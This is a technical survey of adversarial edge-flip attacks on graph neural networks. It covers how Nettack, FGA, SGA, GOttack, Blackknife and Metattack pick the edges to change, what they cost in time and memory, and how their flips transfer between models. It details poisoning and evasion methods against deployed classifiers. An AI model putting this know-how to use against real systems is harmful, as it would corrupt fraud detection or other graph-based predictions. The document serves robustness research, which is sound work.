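# Adversarial attacks on graph neural networks: cost versus effectiveness

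## Graph neural networks, edge attacks and how their cost is counted

A graph neural network (GNN) makes predictions about a graph or its nodes by repeatedly combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. People use GNNs, for example, to sort papers in a citation network by topic or to spot fraud in a network of transactions. Because the prediction for a node depends on its neighbourhood, an attacker who adds or removes a few edges may change that prediction without altering the node's own features.

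Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) published the first attack of this kind on GNNs, Nettack, in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*. Many others have followed. The attacks vary considerably in how often they succeed and far more in how long they take. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks on fifty nodes of a small citation network. The fastest took less than a second and the slowest over two and a half minutes. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how one defines success and cost.

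### A graph and a network that reads it

A graph is a set of N nodes with edges between some pairs of them. Its adjacency matrix A is an N × N table with a 1 in row u and column v if an edge joins u and v, and a 0 otherwise. If edges have no direction, A is symmetric and each edge appears twice. A second table, X, has one row of features per node. In Cora, a citation network often used in this literature, nodes are machine-learning papers, edges are citations, and a paper's features show which of 1,433 listed words it contains. Each paper belongs to one of seven classes.

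Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, used Cora to test the graph convolutional network (GCN), which has since become the usual test model in attack papers. Their copy of Cora had 2,708 papers and 5,429 citation links. Ngo and colleagues count 5,069 links, and Zügner and colleagues used a related graph, Cora-ML, with 2,810 papers, so two results "on Cora" may come from different graphs. The GCN was trained with the labels of only 20 papers per class and had to predict the rest. Training also used the features and links of all the papers, a set-up called transductive learning.

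One GCN layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

H⁽ˡ⁾ is the table of node vectors that enters layer l, starting with X. The matrix Ã is A plus a link from every node to itself, so that a node's new vector also depends on its own features. D̃ has the degree d_u of each node u on its diagonal (the number of edges at u, including the self-link), and the two square roots scale the entry for nodes u and v by 1/√(d_u d_v). W⁽ˡ⁾ holds the weights that training adjusts, and σ is a simple non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

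Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network computes a weighted sum of each node's vector and its neighbours' vectors, giving less weight to neighbours with many edges, and passes the result through an ordinary neural layer. They stacked two of these layers, so a prediction depends on everything within two steps of the node. An attacker can therefore change the prediction for a target node by changing edges that do not touch it. Zügner and colleagues call this an influencer attack, as opposed to a direct attack, which changes the target's own edges.

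Adding a single edge can change a node's predicted class, as a toy network with plain averaging and one number per node shows. The network puts a node in class A if the average over the node and its neighbours is positive, and in class B if it is negative. The target has the value 0.2 and its only neighbour has 0.4, so the average is (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3 and the target is in class A. Adding an edge to a node with the value −1.2 changes the average to (0.2 + 0.4 − 1.2)/3 = −0.2, which moves the target to class B. Deleting the target's original edge instead would give an average of 0.2 and leave it in class A. Deletion can only remove neighbours the target already has, whereas an added edge can connect it to any node in the graph.

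If the target has ten neighbours at 0.4 instead of one, the average starts at 4.2/11, about 0.38. Adding the same edge lowers it to 3.0/12 = 0.25, so the target is still classified as A. Pushing the average below zero takes four such edges.

Trained networks behave much the same way. Ngo and colleagues averaged the results of three strong attacks on four GNNs and found that the GNNs misclassified about 88% of the attacked Cora nodes with one edge, compared with 61% of those with five edges, 31% with ten and 6% with fourteen. The decline is uneven (the figure for nodes with twelve edges was 47%), so degree is not the only factor, but nodes with few neighbours are clearly easier to attack.

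### The attack as a search under a budget

Let f_θ be the victim model with weights θ, v the target node and y_v its true class. The attacker looks for a changed adjacency matrix A′ that does the most harm within a budget of Δ edge flips, a flip being the addition of an absent edge or the removal of a present one:

$$\max_{A'}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(A',X)_v,\ y_v\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|A'-A\|_0\le\Delta$$

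The double bars with the subscript 0 count the entries that differ, and the count is halved because flipping one undirected edge changes two entries. The loss 𝓛 can be the ordinary training loss or the classification margin with its sign reversed, which is what Nettack maximises. The margin is the model's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class, and the prediction is wrong once the margin drops below zero.

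The budget for an attack on one node is usually a small whole number of edge flips. Ngo and colleagues tested budgets of one to five. For an attack on a whole graph, papers tend to state the budget as a share of the existing edges, as *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) does. On Cora, which has 5,429 edges, a budget of five per cent allows 271 flips.

The budget is a crude way to keep an attack unnoticed. Zügner and colleagues thought a limit on the number of changes was too weak alone, so they also required the degree distribution to stay almost the same. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) kept that rule and also forbade disconnecting any node entirely. Such rules reduce the set of permissible edge flips but require an additional check for each candidate.

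What θ stands for depends on when the attacker strikes. In an evasion attack the victim has already learned its weights from the clean graph, and they stay fixed. In a poisoning attack the change comes before training, so the weights themselves depend on A′:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(A',X)\big)$$

Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, write evasion and poisoning as one objective in which only the graph inside the training loss differs. An exact poisoning attack would take far more computation, though, because it would have to retrain the model for every candidate A′. Zügner and colleagues still consider poisoning more realistic than assuming frozen weights, because a transductive model trains on the same graph it makes predictions about.

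*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) describes two ways to attack a model that will be retrained on the changed graph. The attacker can find edges that work as an evasion attack and hope the damage survives retraining, or can differentiate through the training steps. The damage often does survive. Ngo and colleagues measured Nettack's success before and after retraining, averaged over three citation networks and four GNNs. With a single edge flip, Nettack succeeded on 27.8% of targets before retraining and 32.5% after it. On PubMed, the largest of the three networks, retraining made the attack slightly less successful.

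The formula above describes a targeted attack on one chosen node. A global attack tries to lower accuracy over the whole graph, so it has to find a single changed graph on which the model misclassifies many nodes at once. Dai and colleagues argue that only poisoning can do this, since an evasion attack cannot change the model's weights. That seems too strict, because *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* lists two global evasion attacks, and altered edges change the inputs of many nodes even if the model is not retrained.

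Studies of global and targeted attacks both report a misclassification rate, but they define it differently. For global attacks, Zügner and Günnemann define it as one minus accuracy. For targeted attacks, it is the share of attacked, previously correctly classified nodes that the victim misclassifies after the attack. A victim with 80% accuracy on the clean graph therefore starts at 20% on the global measure and 0% on the targeted one. The budgets also add up differently. Ngo and colleagues restore the graph after each target, so fifty targeted attacks with a budget of one produce fifty graphs with one changed edge each, rather than one graph with fifty changed edges.

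The success rate also depends on which nodes are attacked. Zügner and colleagues chose the ten correctly classified nodes with the highest margin, the ten with the lowest and twenty at random, and most later papers did the same. Such a sample includes few nodes with many neighbours, which are harder to attack.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim model's weights and can compute gradients through the model. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has the graph, the features and the training labels, and uses them to train a surrogate for the victim model. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither weights nor labels and can at most query the victim model for predictions. Ngo and colleagues define the three settings in roughly this way, and so does *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022).

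Other papers define the levels of attacker knowledge differently. Dai and colleagues use only two levels and count anything short of access to the victim's parameters as black-box, even if the attacker has the training labels. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) also classes attacks that use a local surrogate as black-box, while *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graphs* (2020) calls them "no-box". In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), a black-box attacker sees the adjacency matrix, the features and the victim's output. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (2018) limits the attacker to queries on some of the samples. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (2018) had already described that narrower setting as the "restrict" variant of black-box attack, one step harder than its "practical" variant.

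Dai and colleagues classify Nettack as black-box, Ngo and colleagues as grey-box, and *PEANUT* (2026) as white-box. Each classification is defensible because Nettack has complete access to its surrogate and none to the victim. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) notes more generally that the same gradient method is white-box when it differentiates through the victim and a transfer-based black-box attack when it differentiates through a surrogate. These categories are a poor guide to an attack's cost. Listing what the attack requires (weights, labels, features, query responses from the victim) is more informative. *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graphs* sensibly separates knowledge of the model from knowledge of the data, since an attacker may have one without the other.

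### How many edges there are to choose from

Cora's 2,708 nodes form 2,708 × 2,707 / 2 = 3,665,278 pairs. An attacker can flip any pair, removing the edge between the two nodes if there is one and adding an edge otherwise. Cora has only about five thousand edges, so nearly all possible flips are additions.

On Cora, an attacker with a budget of one flip could in principle try every possible flip. With a budget of two, there are about 6.7 trillion sets of flips, and with five about 5.5 × 10³⁰. For a global attack with 271 flips, the number of possible sets has more than 1,200 digits. Zügner and Günnemann give the general growth as N^(2Δ), where N is the number of nodes and Δ is the budget. A single run of a GCN takes little computation, because the work grows only in proportion to the number of edges, but the number of runs soon becomes impractical. If testing one changed graph took a millisecond,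 trying every single flip would take an hour and trying every pair of flips about two centuries.

All practical attacks therefore search only a small part of this space. A direct attack on one node considers only the edges at that node, which leaves 2,707 candidates on Cora. There are still about 10¹⁵ possible sets of five flips, so most attacks also work greedily. They score every candidate, make the best flip, and then score again, which takes about 13,500 evaluations for a budget of five flips. However, a greedy attack never undoes an early flip, even when a later one has made it pointless.

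Attackers can also save computation by using gradients. One backward pass through a model estimates how much changing the connection between each pair of nodes would raise the loss. The estimate holds for a tiny change in an entry of A, but a flip changes the entry from 0 to 1 or back, so the pair with the steepest gradient may not be the most harmful one to flip. Projected gradient methods postpone this problem by letting entries take values between 0 and 1 during the search and converting them to whole edges at the end, which also lets the methods revise early decisions.

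### Counting the cost

For an attack on T targets the running time splits into two parts:

$$C(T) = P + T\cdot s$$

P is the time the attacker spends once on preparation, such as training a surrogate or a learned perturbation ranker. The ranker is a model that scores candidate edge changes by expected harm, so that the attack can choose the highest-scoring ones. The term s is the time it takes to choose the edges for one target, which grows with the budget for a greedy attack. The average time per target is P/T + s, so preparation matters less as the number of targets, T, grows.

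Which of two attacks is faster can depend on the number of targets. Suppose one attack trains a surrogate in 1 second and then needs 0.5 seconds per target, while another trains a ranker for 60 seconds and then needs 0.1 seconds per target. For 50 targets, the first takes 26 seconds in total and the second 65; for 1,000 targets, they take 501 and 160 seconds. They break even at about 148 targets, but a paper that reported only the time per target would make the ranker look faster for any number. *PEANUT* describes this trade-off for an attack that adds new nodes to a graph, where a trained generator avoids a new optimisation for each graph but has to be trained first.

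A global attack makes one set of changes for the whole graph, so T is 1 and the preparation serves only that set. If an attack retrains its surrogate after every flip, the training counts toward s instead of P and is multiplied by the number of flips.

Published timings do not always separate P from s. Ngo and colleagues divide running time into surrogate training, which belongs to P, and a "pre-attack" stage and the attack itself, which belong to s. For the Fast Gradient Attack (FGA), which picks edges by their gradient, their breakdown on Cora gives 0.73 seconds for surrogate training, but their total for fifty targets is only 0.36 seconds, so the total apparently excludes that training.

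Running time also leaves out other limits, such as memory, which can rule out an attack before time does. Storing a gradient for every pair of N nodes takes a table with N² entries. That table is small for Cora, but for OGB-arXiv, a citation graph of 169,343 papers, it has nearly 29 billion entries and takes about 115 gigabytes at four bytes each. Ngo and colleagues could not run FGA on that graph using graphics cards with 44 gigabytes of memory.

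Some attacks learn from the target model's responses to queries. Each query may cost money, and a burst of queries may attract notice, so an attack's cost should include the number of queries as well as the running time. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) mentions a black-box attack with a proven sublinear bound on the number of queries.

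An attacker also needs access to data. Training a surrogate takes labels, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* points out that an attacker cannot always get them. Some attacks need the node features. Others need the victim's embeddings (the vectors its hidden layers compute for each node), which a service that returns only a predicted class does not expose. Every edge attack also assumes that the attacker can edit the graph. Dai and colleagues give the example of an online shop, where an attacker would have to break into accounts or servers to change the links of existing accounts, but could easily open new accounts.

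## Nettack: one trained surrogate and a search over edges

An attacker who uses Nettack trains a surrogate that is simpler than the victim, searches for the edge flips that most damage the surrogate's prediction for the target, and counts on those flips to mislead the victim too. One surrogate serves every target, so the attacker trains it only once. (Metattack, the subject of the next section, retrains its surrogate after every flip.)

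### A GCN without its non-linear step

A two-layer GCN applies the non-linear function σ between its layers. Zügner and colleagues leave σ out of the surrogate. The two weight tables then multiply into a single table W, and the whole network becomes

$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat{A}^{2}XW\big),\qquad \hat{A}=\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$$

Here XW scores each node for every class using only that node's features. Multiplying by Â² replaces each node's scores with a weighted sum of the scores of all nodes within two steps of it, and the softmax turns these sums into probabilities.

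The attacker trains W normally on the clean graph. In the original experiments, 20% of the nodes had labels. The attacker trained the surrogate on half of those labels and stopped when the error on the other half began to rise. W then stays fixed throughout the search and is reused for every target.

For a target v with true class y, Nettack tries to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}_s(A)=\max_{c\neq y}\,[\hat{A}^{2}XW]_{v,c}-[\hat{A}^{2}XW]_{v,y}$$

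This is the surrogate's classification margin with its sign reversed, so a positive value means the surrogate misclassifies the target. The softmax is missing because its normalizer is the same for all of a node's classes and cancels in a difference of log-probabilities.

### Scoring a flip without rerunning the model

The score of a candidate flip is this loss after the flip. Edge flips don't change the features, and W is fixed, so XW is constant. Scoring a flip therefore only requires recomputing the target's row of Â².

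In a small example, a target t has one neighbour, a, and a candidate node b has no edges. The rival class's score in XW minus the score of t's true class is −1 for t, −1 for a and +4 for b. The loss is the sum of these differences, weighted by t's row of Â². Counting self-links, t and a both have degree 2 and weight 1/2, so the loss is −1. Adding an edge between t and b raises their degrees to 3 and 2. The weights become 0.44 for t and 0.34 for each of a and b, so the loss rises to −0.44 − 0.34 + 4 × 0.34 = 0.58, and the surrogate misclassifies t.

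A real target has many more nodes within two steps, and computing Â² afresh for thousands of candidates would be slow. For two different nodes u and v, the entry is

$$[\hat{A}^{2}]_{uv}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}\left(\frac{a_{uv}}{d_u}+\frac{a_{uv}}{d_v}+\sum_{k}\frac{a_{uk}\,a_{kv}}{d_k}\right)$$

where a_uv is 1 if an edge joins u and v, the degrees include the self-link, and the sum runs over the neighbours that u and v share. Flipping the edge between nodes m and n changes two degrees by one each, so only the terms that contain one of those degrees, or the edge itself, need to change. Nettack subtracts the old terms and adds the new ones. The work for one entry is the same however large the graph is, and Zügner and colleagues prove that the result is exact.

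Nettack uses these scores in a greedy search over the permissible edge flips. It can also change node features, for instance by adding a word to a paper. The surrogate is linear in X, so the gradient gives the exact effect of a feature change. Each round of the search makes the single edge or feature change with the highest score.

If the attacker changes only edges, the search time is proportional to Δ · |𝒜| · N · h, where 𝒜 is the set of nodes whose edges the attacker may change and h is the number of nodes within two steps of the target. A direct attack has only the target in 𝒜, so an attack through five influencer nodes takes about five times as long.

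Exact scoring matters because gradients can be misleading on a graph. When Zügner and colleagues plotted the gradient for individual entries of A against the actual change in loss, the gradient was often wrong, in some cases even about whether a flip would help the attacker. Nettack avoids that error, but its scores are exact only for the surrogate and are estimates for the victim.

### Keeping the degrees plausible

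Nettack discards any flip that would make the graph's degrees look suspicious. In many real networks the number of nodes with degree d falls roughly as d^(−α), a pattern known as a power law. Nettack fits an exponent α to the original degrees, another to the changed degrees and a third to both sets pooled. It then computes

$$\Lambda=2\,\ell_{\text{original}}+2\,\ell_{\text{changed}}-2\,\ell_{\text{pooled}}$$

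Each ℓ is the log-likelihood of a set of degrees under its fitted power law. A large Λ means two separate power laws fit the degrees better than a shared one, which suggests tampering.

Nettack permits a flip only if Λ stays below about 0.004, whereas a conventional 5% significance test would allow values up to 3.84. Nettack's threshold is so strict that two samples from the same power law would fail it 95% of the time. The check takes little compute because a flip changes only two degrees, so Nettack can update Λ in constant time.

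However, the test applies to the whole graph, so a target with three neighbours and a budget of five may end up with eight, which anyone looking at that node would notice. In the original experiments, the direct attack still succeeded under this restriction. Without the restriction, each flip moved the degree distribution further from the original.

### The 2018 experiments

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on Cora-ML, the citation network Citeseer (2,110 papers, 3,757 edges) and PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs with 16,714 links. They attacked forty nodes in each of five random splits of the labels, with a budget of two more changes than the target's degree. They then trained three victim models on the changed graphs: a GCN, a Column Network (CLN, another neural network for linked data) and DeepWalk, which learns a vector for each node from random walks and ignores the features.

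The baselines were a gradient attack adapted from image classification and a random attack that adds edges from the target to nodes of other classes. The table gives the percentage of targets that each victim model still classified correctly, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | Cora-ML: GCN | CLN | DeepWalk | PolBlogs: GCN | CLN | DeepWalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 84 | 82 | 93 | 92 | 63 |
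| Random | 61 | 52 | 46 | 36 | 56 | 30 |
| Gradient | 3 | 18 | 10 | 41 | 55 | 37 |
| Nettack, direct | 1 | 17 | 2 | 6 | 47 | 6 |
| Nettack, influencer | 67 | 68 | 59 | 86 | 62 | 91 |

Results on Citeseer were similar to those on Cora-ML. On both citation networks, the plain gradient attack was nearly as strong as Nettack against the GCN. Exact scoring helped mainly on PolBlogs, where the gradient attack did slightly worse than random edges. The influencer version was far weaker everywhere. DeepWalk classified more of the PolBlogs targets correctly after that attack than before it, and Zügner and colleagues don't explain why.

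The budgets were generous, and against the GCN and CLN they also allowed feature changes. But changing edges alone seems to be enough. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* restricted Nettack to edge flips, with a budget equal to the target's degree, and the GCN classified only 2.4% of 1,000 Cora targets correctly.

Raising the budget with degree also removes most of the protection that a target gets from having many neighbours. Targets with one to five neighbours survived Nettack 0.3% of the time, compared with 5% of the time for those with a hundred or more. But the budget for a node with a hundred neighbours was 102 flips, which few real attackers could make unnoticed.

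Zügner and colleagues discussed running time only briefly. They found that it grew in proportion to the number of flips and to the number of influencer nodes, as the formula predicts. Their program scored the candidates one at a time, but they noted that it could easily score them in parallel. Nettack had no published competitor at the time, so they could not compare its speed with another attack's.

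### FGA: one gradient for every pair

The Fast Gradient Attack (FGA) scores every pair of nodes with a single backward pass. In *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained an ordinary GCN, with its nonlinearity σ, and differentiated the target's loss with respect to every entry of A. Adding an edge should raise the loss where the gradient is positive, and removing one should raise it where the gradient is negative. FGA skips pairs where the sign calls for adding an edge that already exists or removing one that doesn't. It flips the remaining pair with the largest gradient in absolute value, then recomputes the whole gradient on the changed graph.

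Chen and colleagues attacked twenty nodes of each class, allowing up to twenty edge flips per node. On Cora, the direct version of FGA made the GCN misclassify every target and needed 3.2 flips on average. Nettack succeeded on 93% of targets and averaged 6.1 flips. That average counts each failure as twenty flips, but without the failures it would still be about five.

Chen and colleagues also timed Nettack and FGA on Cora. Both attacks took longer in proportion to the number of flips, and Nettack was much slower throughout. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Nettack's degree test. But that test takes constant time per candidate, so more of the extra time probably comes from scoring thousands of candidates separately, whereas FGA handles all of them in one matrix computation.

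Each group found its own attack to be stronger. Their comparisons used different budgets, samples of targets and gradient attacks. Chen and colleagues' gradient attack recomputes the gradient after every flip. Ngo and colleagues later ran both attacks under the same conditions, and at least one of their victim models made more errors under Nettack at most budgets.

FGA can also flip edges anywhere in the graph, which lowered the average on Cora from 3.2 flips per target to 2.5. This is a small improvement, given that the attacker must consider all 3.7 million pairs of nodes instead of the 2,707 that include the target, with a gradient table of N² entries.

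### SGA: a small subgraph around the target

A two-layer model's prediction for the target depends only on nodes within two steps of it. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* therefore introduces the Simplified Gradient-based Attack (SGA), which works only on the subgraph of those nodes. Its surrogate has the same linear form as Nettack's.

The subgraph alone offers few useful edges to add, because it leaves out nearly all the nodes that the target might connect to. SGA therefore adds a short list of outside nodes. It finds the class that the surrogate ranks second for the target, computes the gradient for an edge from the target to each node of that class, and keeps one node for each flip in the budget. Then, like FGA on a tiny graph, it repeatedly flips the edge with the most promising gradient and recomputes the gradients. If a new edge brings more nodes within two steps of the target,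 the subgraph grows to include them.

SGA also divides the surrogate's scores by 5 before the softmax, to keep the gradient from vanishing when the surrogate gives one class a probability near 1. FGA's loss has this problem because it depends only on the probability of the true class. SGA's loss is a difference of two log-probabilities, so the softmax's denominator cancels, as it does in Nettack. Dividing the scores by a constant therefore can't change how SGA ranks the flips, and should help only with rounding errors.

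The experiments used direct attacks on 1,000 random targets per graph, with a budget equal to the target's degree. Victims were retrained on the changed graph. The comparison included Nettack and a variant of GradArgmax, a gradient attack from *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*. The original GradArgmax used gradients only for existing edges, so it could only delete edges. The variant stores the full matrix and can also add edges, but it computes the gradient only once per target. Each cell of the table gives the search time per target, followed by the percentage of targets that a GCN still classified correctly.

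| Graph | Nodes | GradArgmax variant | Nettack | SGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 0.188 s, 13.2% | 0.722 s, 6.0% | 0.006 s, 3.8% |
| Cora | 2,485 | 0.297 s, 32.6% | 1.151 s, 2.4% | 0.011 s, 2.1% |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 13.856 s, 15.8% | 39.526 s, 3.4% | 0.020 s, 2.0% |
| Reddit | 232,965 | out of memory | did not finish | 12.236 s, 5.4% |

SGA was about a hundred times as fast as Nettack on the two small graphs and nearly two thousand times as fast on PubMed, and it succeeded at least as often. Nettack took 34 times as long per target on PubMed as on Cora because it has to score an edge from the target to every other node, while SGA's time per target less than doubled.

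For a direct attack, *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* gives an expected speed-up of N/(d² + d), where d is the average degree. The formula gives 134 for Citeseer, close to the measured 120. For PubMed it gives about 800, well below the measured figure, so part of the speed-up there must come from how the two programs run. SGA's expected advantage shrinks as d grows. Reddit's nodes have about a hundred neighbours each, so the two-step subgraph and the budgets are both large, and one target takes twelve seconds.

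These times all exclude training the surrogate. If the surrogate takes one second to train, that equals the search time for 91 targets at 0.011 seconds each. An attacker with a handful of targets on a sparse graph would save almost no time with a search faster than SGA's, because nearly all the time already goes to training the surrogate.

### GOttack: orbits as a filter

*GOttack* (Alom, Ngo et al., 2025) shortens the list of candidates using the shape of the graph around each one. It counts graphlets, which are small connected patterns of nodes that include every edge between those nodes in the graph. An orbit is a set of positions in a graphlet that can be swapped without changing the pattern.

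Reversing a chain of five nodes, a–b–c–d–e, swaps a with e and b with d but leaves the chain's structure unchanged. The two ends therefore form one orbit (number 15 in the standard list), their neighbours b and d form another (16), and the middle node c has an orbit to itself (17). In a fork with a handle a–b–c and two prongs x and y attached to c, swapping x and y changes nothing, so the prongs share an orbit. Node a, at the end of the handle, has no counterpart and is alone in orbit 18.

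The 30 such patterns with two to five nodes contain 73 orbits in total. GOttack counts how often each node of the graph occupies each orbit and labels the node with its two most frequent orbits. Its candidates are the nodes labelled 1518, which appear most often at the end of a chain or of a fork's handle. Alom and colleagues argue that these nodes lie on the outskirts of the graph, where a random walk takes a long time to reach them. In a homophilous graph, a distant node is likely to have a different class from the target, which makes it a harmful new neighbour. Alom and colleagues expect a weaker effect in heterophilous graphs.

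The argument is loose because a node can be the end of many five-node chains and still have plenty of neighbours outside them. Alom and colleagues also claim that established gradient attacks already favour these nodes, but their counts are mixed. On Cora, 24% of the nodes have the label 1518, and FGA used one of them in 60% of its first flips. On Citeseer, 22% of the nodes have the label, and FGA showed no preference for them, using one in 20% of its first flips. SGA did favour them on Citeseer, using one in 37% of its first flips.

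GOttack's orbit step has no trained weights, although the paper's subtitle includes the phrase "Graph Orbits Learning" and its abstract gives a training time. The step counts orbits once for the whole graph before the attack, then applies a fixed rule that picks out label 1518. To choose among the remaining candidates, GOttack trains a linear GCN on the graph and its labels, computes the surrogate's loss for each candidate edge, and takes the worst one for the target. Like Nettack, it updates the target's row of Â² step by step. GOttack is best understood as Nettack with a shorter list of candidates, and it depends just as much on a surrogate and on training labels.

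On Cora, the filter cuts the candidates to about a quarter. Alom and colleagues report that GOttack took about 55% of the time of the fastest competing attack. Even with Nettack's search time cut to a quarter, GOttack would be much slower than SGA on the timings in the table above, so the 55% presumably depends a good deal on the programs they compared. Counting the orbits adds to the preparation time P, so the filter saves time overall only when there are enough targets. In the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, which shares authors with *GOttack*, GOttack's search time for one flip on OGB-arXiv was 615 seconds, compared with 1,256 for Nettack and 0.52 for SGA.

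### Why flips transfer to other models

All four attacks choose their flips on a surrogate model and rely on them to work on the victim model. This often succeeds because both models learn from the same graph. If the surrogate associates a paper's features with theory, the victim probably will too, and a link to that paper will shift the target's prediction towards theory in any model that averages over neighbours.

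DeepWalk is a harder test because it uses neither features nor graph convolutions. Yet Zügner and colleagues found that Nettack reduced its accuracy on the Cora-ML targets from 82% to 2%. The added edges send random walks that start at the target into the wrong part of the graph. Because the attack damages the graph itself, the attacker doesn't need to guess the victim's architecture.

Chen and colleagues tested FGA's flips on five embedding methods, including DeepWalk, and reported that the direct version succeeded on 96 to 100% of Cora targets. It needed 5.6 to 6.4 flips on average, compared with 3.2 against the GCN. These success rates are weak evidence about the surrogate, because the budget was twenty flips and most papers in the graph have only a few links, so almost any edges to the wrong class are enough. DICE, which trains no model and instead cuts random links of the target and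 adds random links to nodes of other classes, fooled DeepWalk on 94% of the same kind of targets, but the GCN on only 55%.

The more a victim model's way of combining neighbours differs from the surrogate's, the less well the attack transfers. After SGA's direct attack on Cora, a retrained model of the surrogate's own type classified 1.5% of the targets correctly, and a GCN classified 2.1%. GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, classified 15.9% correctly. Cluster-GCN, which splits the graph into clusters and passes information only within them, classified 17.6%. GraphSAGE had the highest accuracy, at 25.8%.

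*Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* suggests reasons for these differences. GraphSAGE keeps a node's own vector separate from the summary of its neighbours, and an edge attack can't change the node's own features. GAT can give little weight to a neighbour that the attack added, and Cluster-GCN's clustering may cut the added edges before any information passes along them. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't isolate any of them. All three models classified more than 80% of the targets correctly on the clean graph, so even GraphSAGE lost most of its accuracy.

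Influencer attacks transfer much less well. On PubMed, GraphSAGE classified 86.1% of targets correctly on the clean graph and 85.4% after Nettack's influencer attack. The same flips reduced accuracy from 84.2% to 61.4% for the surrogate's own type of model. A change two steps away reaches the target only through its neighbours, and a victim model that combines neighbours differently from the surrogate can fail to pass the change on.

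### Training on what the attacker can see

In the experiments so far, the attacker saw the whole graph. Zügner and colleagues also tested Nettack with only the part of Cora-ML nearest the target, training the surrogate on that part and copying the resulting flips into the full graph. A direct attack still did considerable damage when the attacker saw 10% of the graph, though it needed more flips. The influencer attack required about 75% of the graph.

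*Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) restricts the attacker's view of the graph further, to only the edges that touch the chosen targets. The attacker also knows the targets' true labels, the features of their neighbours, and the features of a limited set of nodes that could become new neighbours. The graphs are heterogeneous, meaning they have several types of node and edge, such as authors, papers and venues joined by "wrote" and "published in". Blackknife pools the visible edges of all the targets and trains one surrogate on them, with separate weights for each type of edge. It sends no queries to the victim.

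Blackknife chooses the changes with a projected gradient method on the surrogate. It pairs every deletion with an addition of the same type, so the target keeps the same number of edges of each type. Nettack's test of the overall degree distribution does not guarantee this for an individual target. Because each rewiring is one deletion and one addition, a budget of five rewirings allows ten edge flips.

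Gao and colleagues report competitive success rates on three datasets against five victim architectures. Blackknife is an evasion attack, so its flips, unlike Nettack's, didn't have to survive retraining. The attacker also needs more knowledge than it first appears, because the surrogate trains on the true labels of the target nodes, which an outsider may not have.

A surrogate trained this way also lacks some of the information the victim uses. If the victim has two or more layers, its prediction for a node depends on the features of a new neighbour's own neighbours. The attacker can't see those nodes or how many there are. Adding layers to the surrogate doesn't help, because they only propagate the same visible information again.

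## Metattack: retraining the surrogate after every edge change

Nettack trains one surrogate and keeps its weights fixed, even if the victim will later train on the changed graph. This simplification barely weakens the attack when the attacker rewires the neighbourhood of a single target. But when the attacker wants to reduce accuracy over the whole graph, changed edges can also degrade the weights the victim learns, which affect every prediction. Zügner and Günnemann designed Metattack to exploit this effect.

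The attacker's problem then has two levels:

$$\max_{A'}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^{*}(A')}(A',X)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^{*}(A')=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(A',X)\big)$$

The attacker picks a graph A′ at the outer level, and a model trains on it at the inner level. Trying every single-edge flip on Cora would therefore take 3.7 million training runs.

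The attacker wants errors on the unlabelled nodes but doesn't know their true classes. Metattack has two ways of handling this. Meta-Train maximises the loss on the labelled nodes, on the reasoning that a model that can't fit its training nodes will do badly elsewhere too. Meta-Self first trains a surrogate on the clean graph, treats its predictions for the unlabelled nodes as true labels, and maximises the outer-level loss on those nodes. The inner level always trains the surrogate on the real labels.

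### Differentiating through the training steps

Metattack treats the graph as a setting of the training procedure, like a learning rate, and asks how the final loss would respond to a small change in it. Plain gradient descent starts from random weights θ₀ and repeats

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_t,A)$$

for T steps, where α is the step size. The graph A appears in every step, so each θₜ after the first depends on it. Let Jₜ be the derivative of θₜ with respect to A. The starting weights don't depend on the graph, so J₀ = 0, and differentiating the update gives

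$$J_{t+1}=J_t-\alpha\left(\frac{\partial^{2}\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}}{\partial\theta\,\partial A}+\frac{\partial^{2}\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}}{\partial\theta^{2}}\,J_t\right)$$

The first term in the brackets is the direct effect of an edge on this training step. The second carries forward its effects on all earlier steps. After T steps, the chain rule gives the meta-gradient:

$$\nabla_A^{\text{meta}}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial A}+\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial\theta_T}\,J_T$$

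An evasion attack needs only the first term, which measures how changing an edge affects predictions when the weights stay fixed. The second term measures how the change affects predictions through the learned weights.

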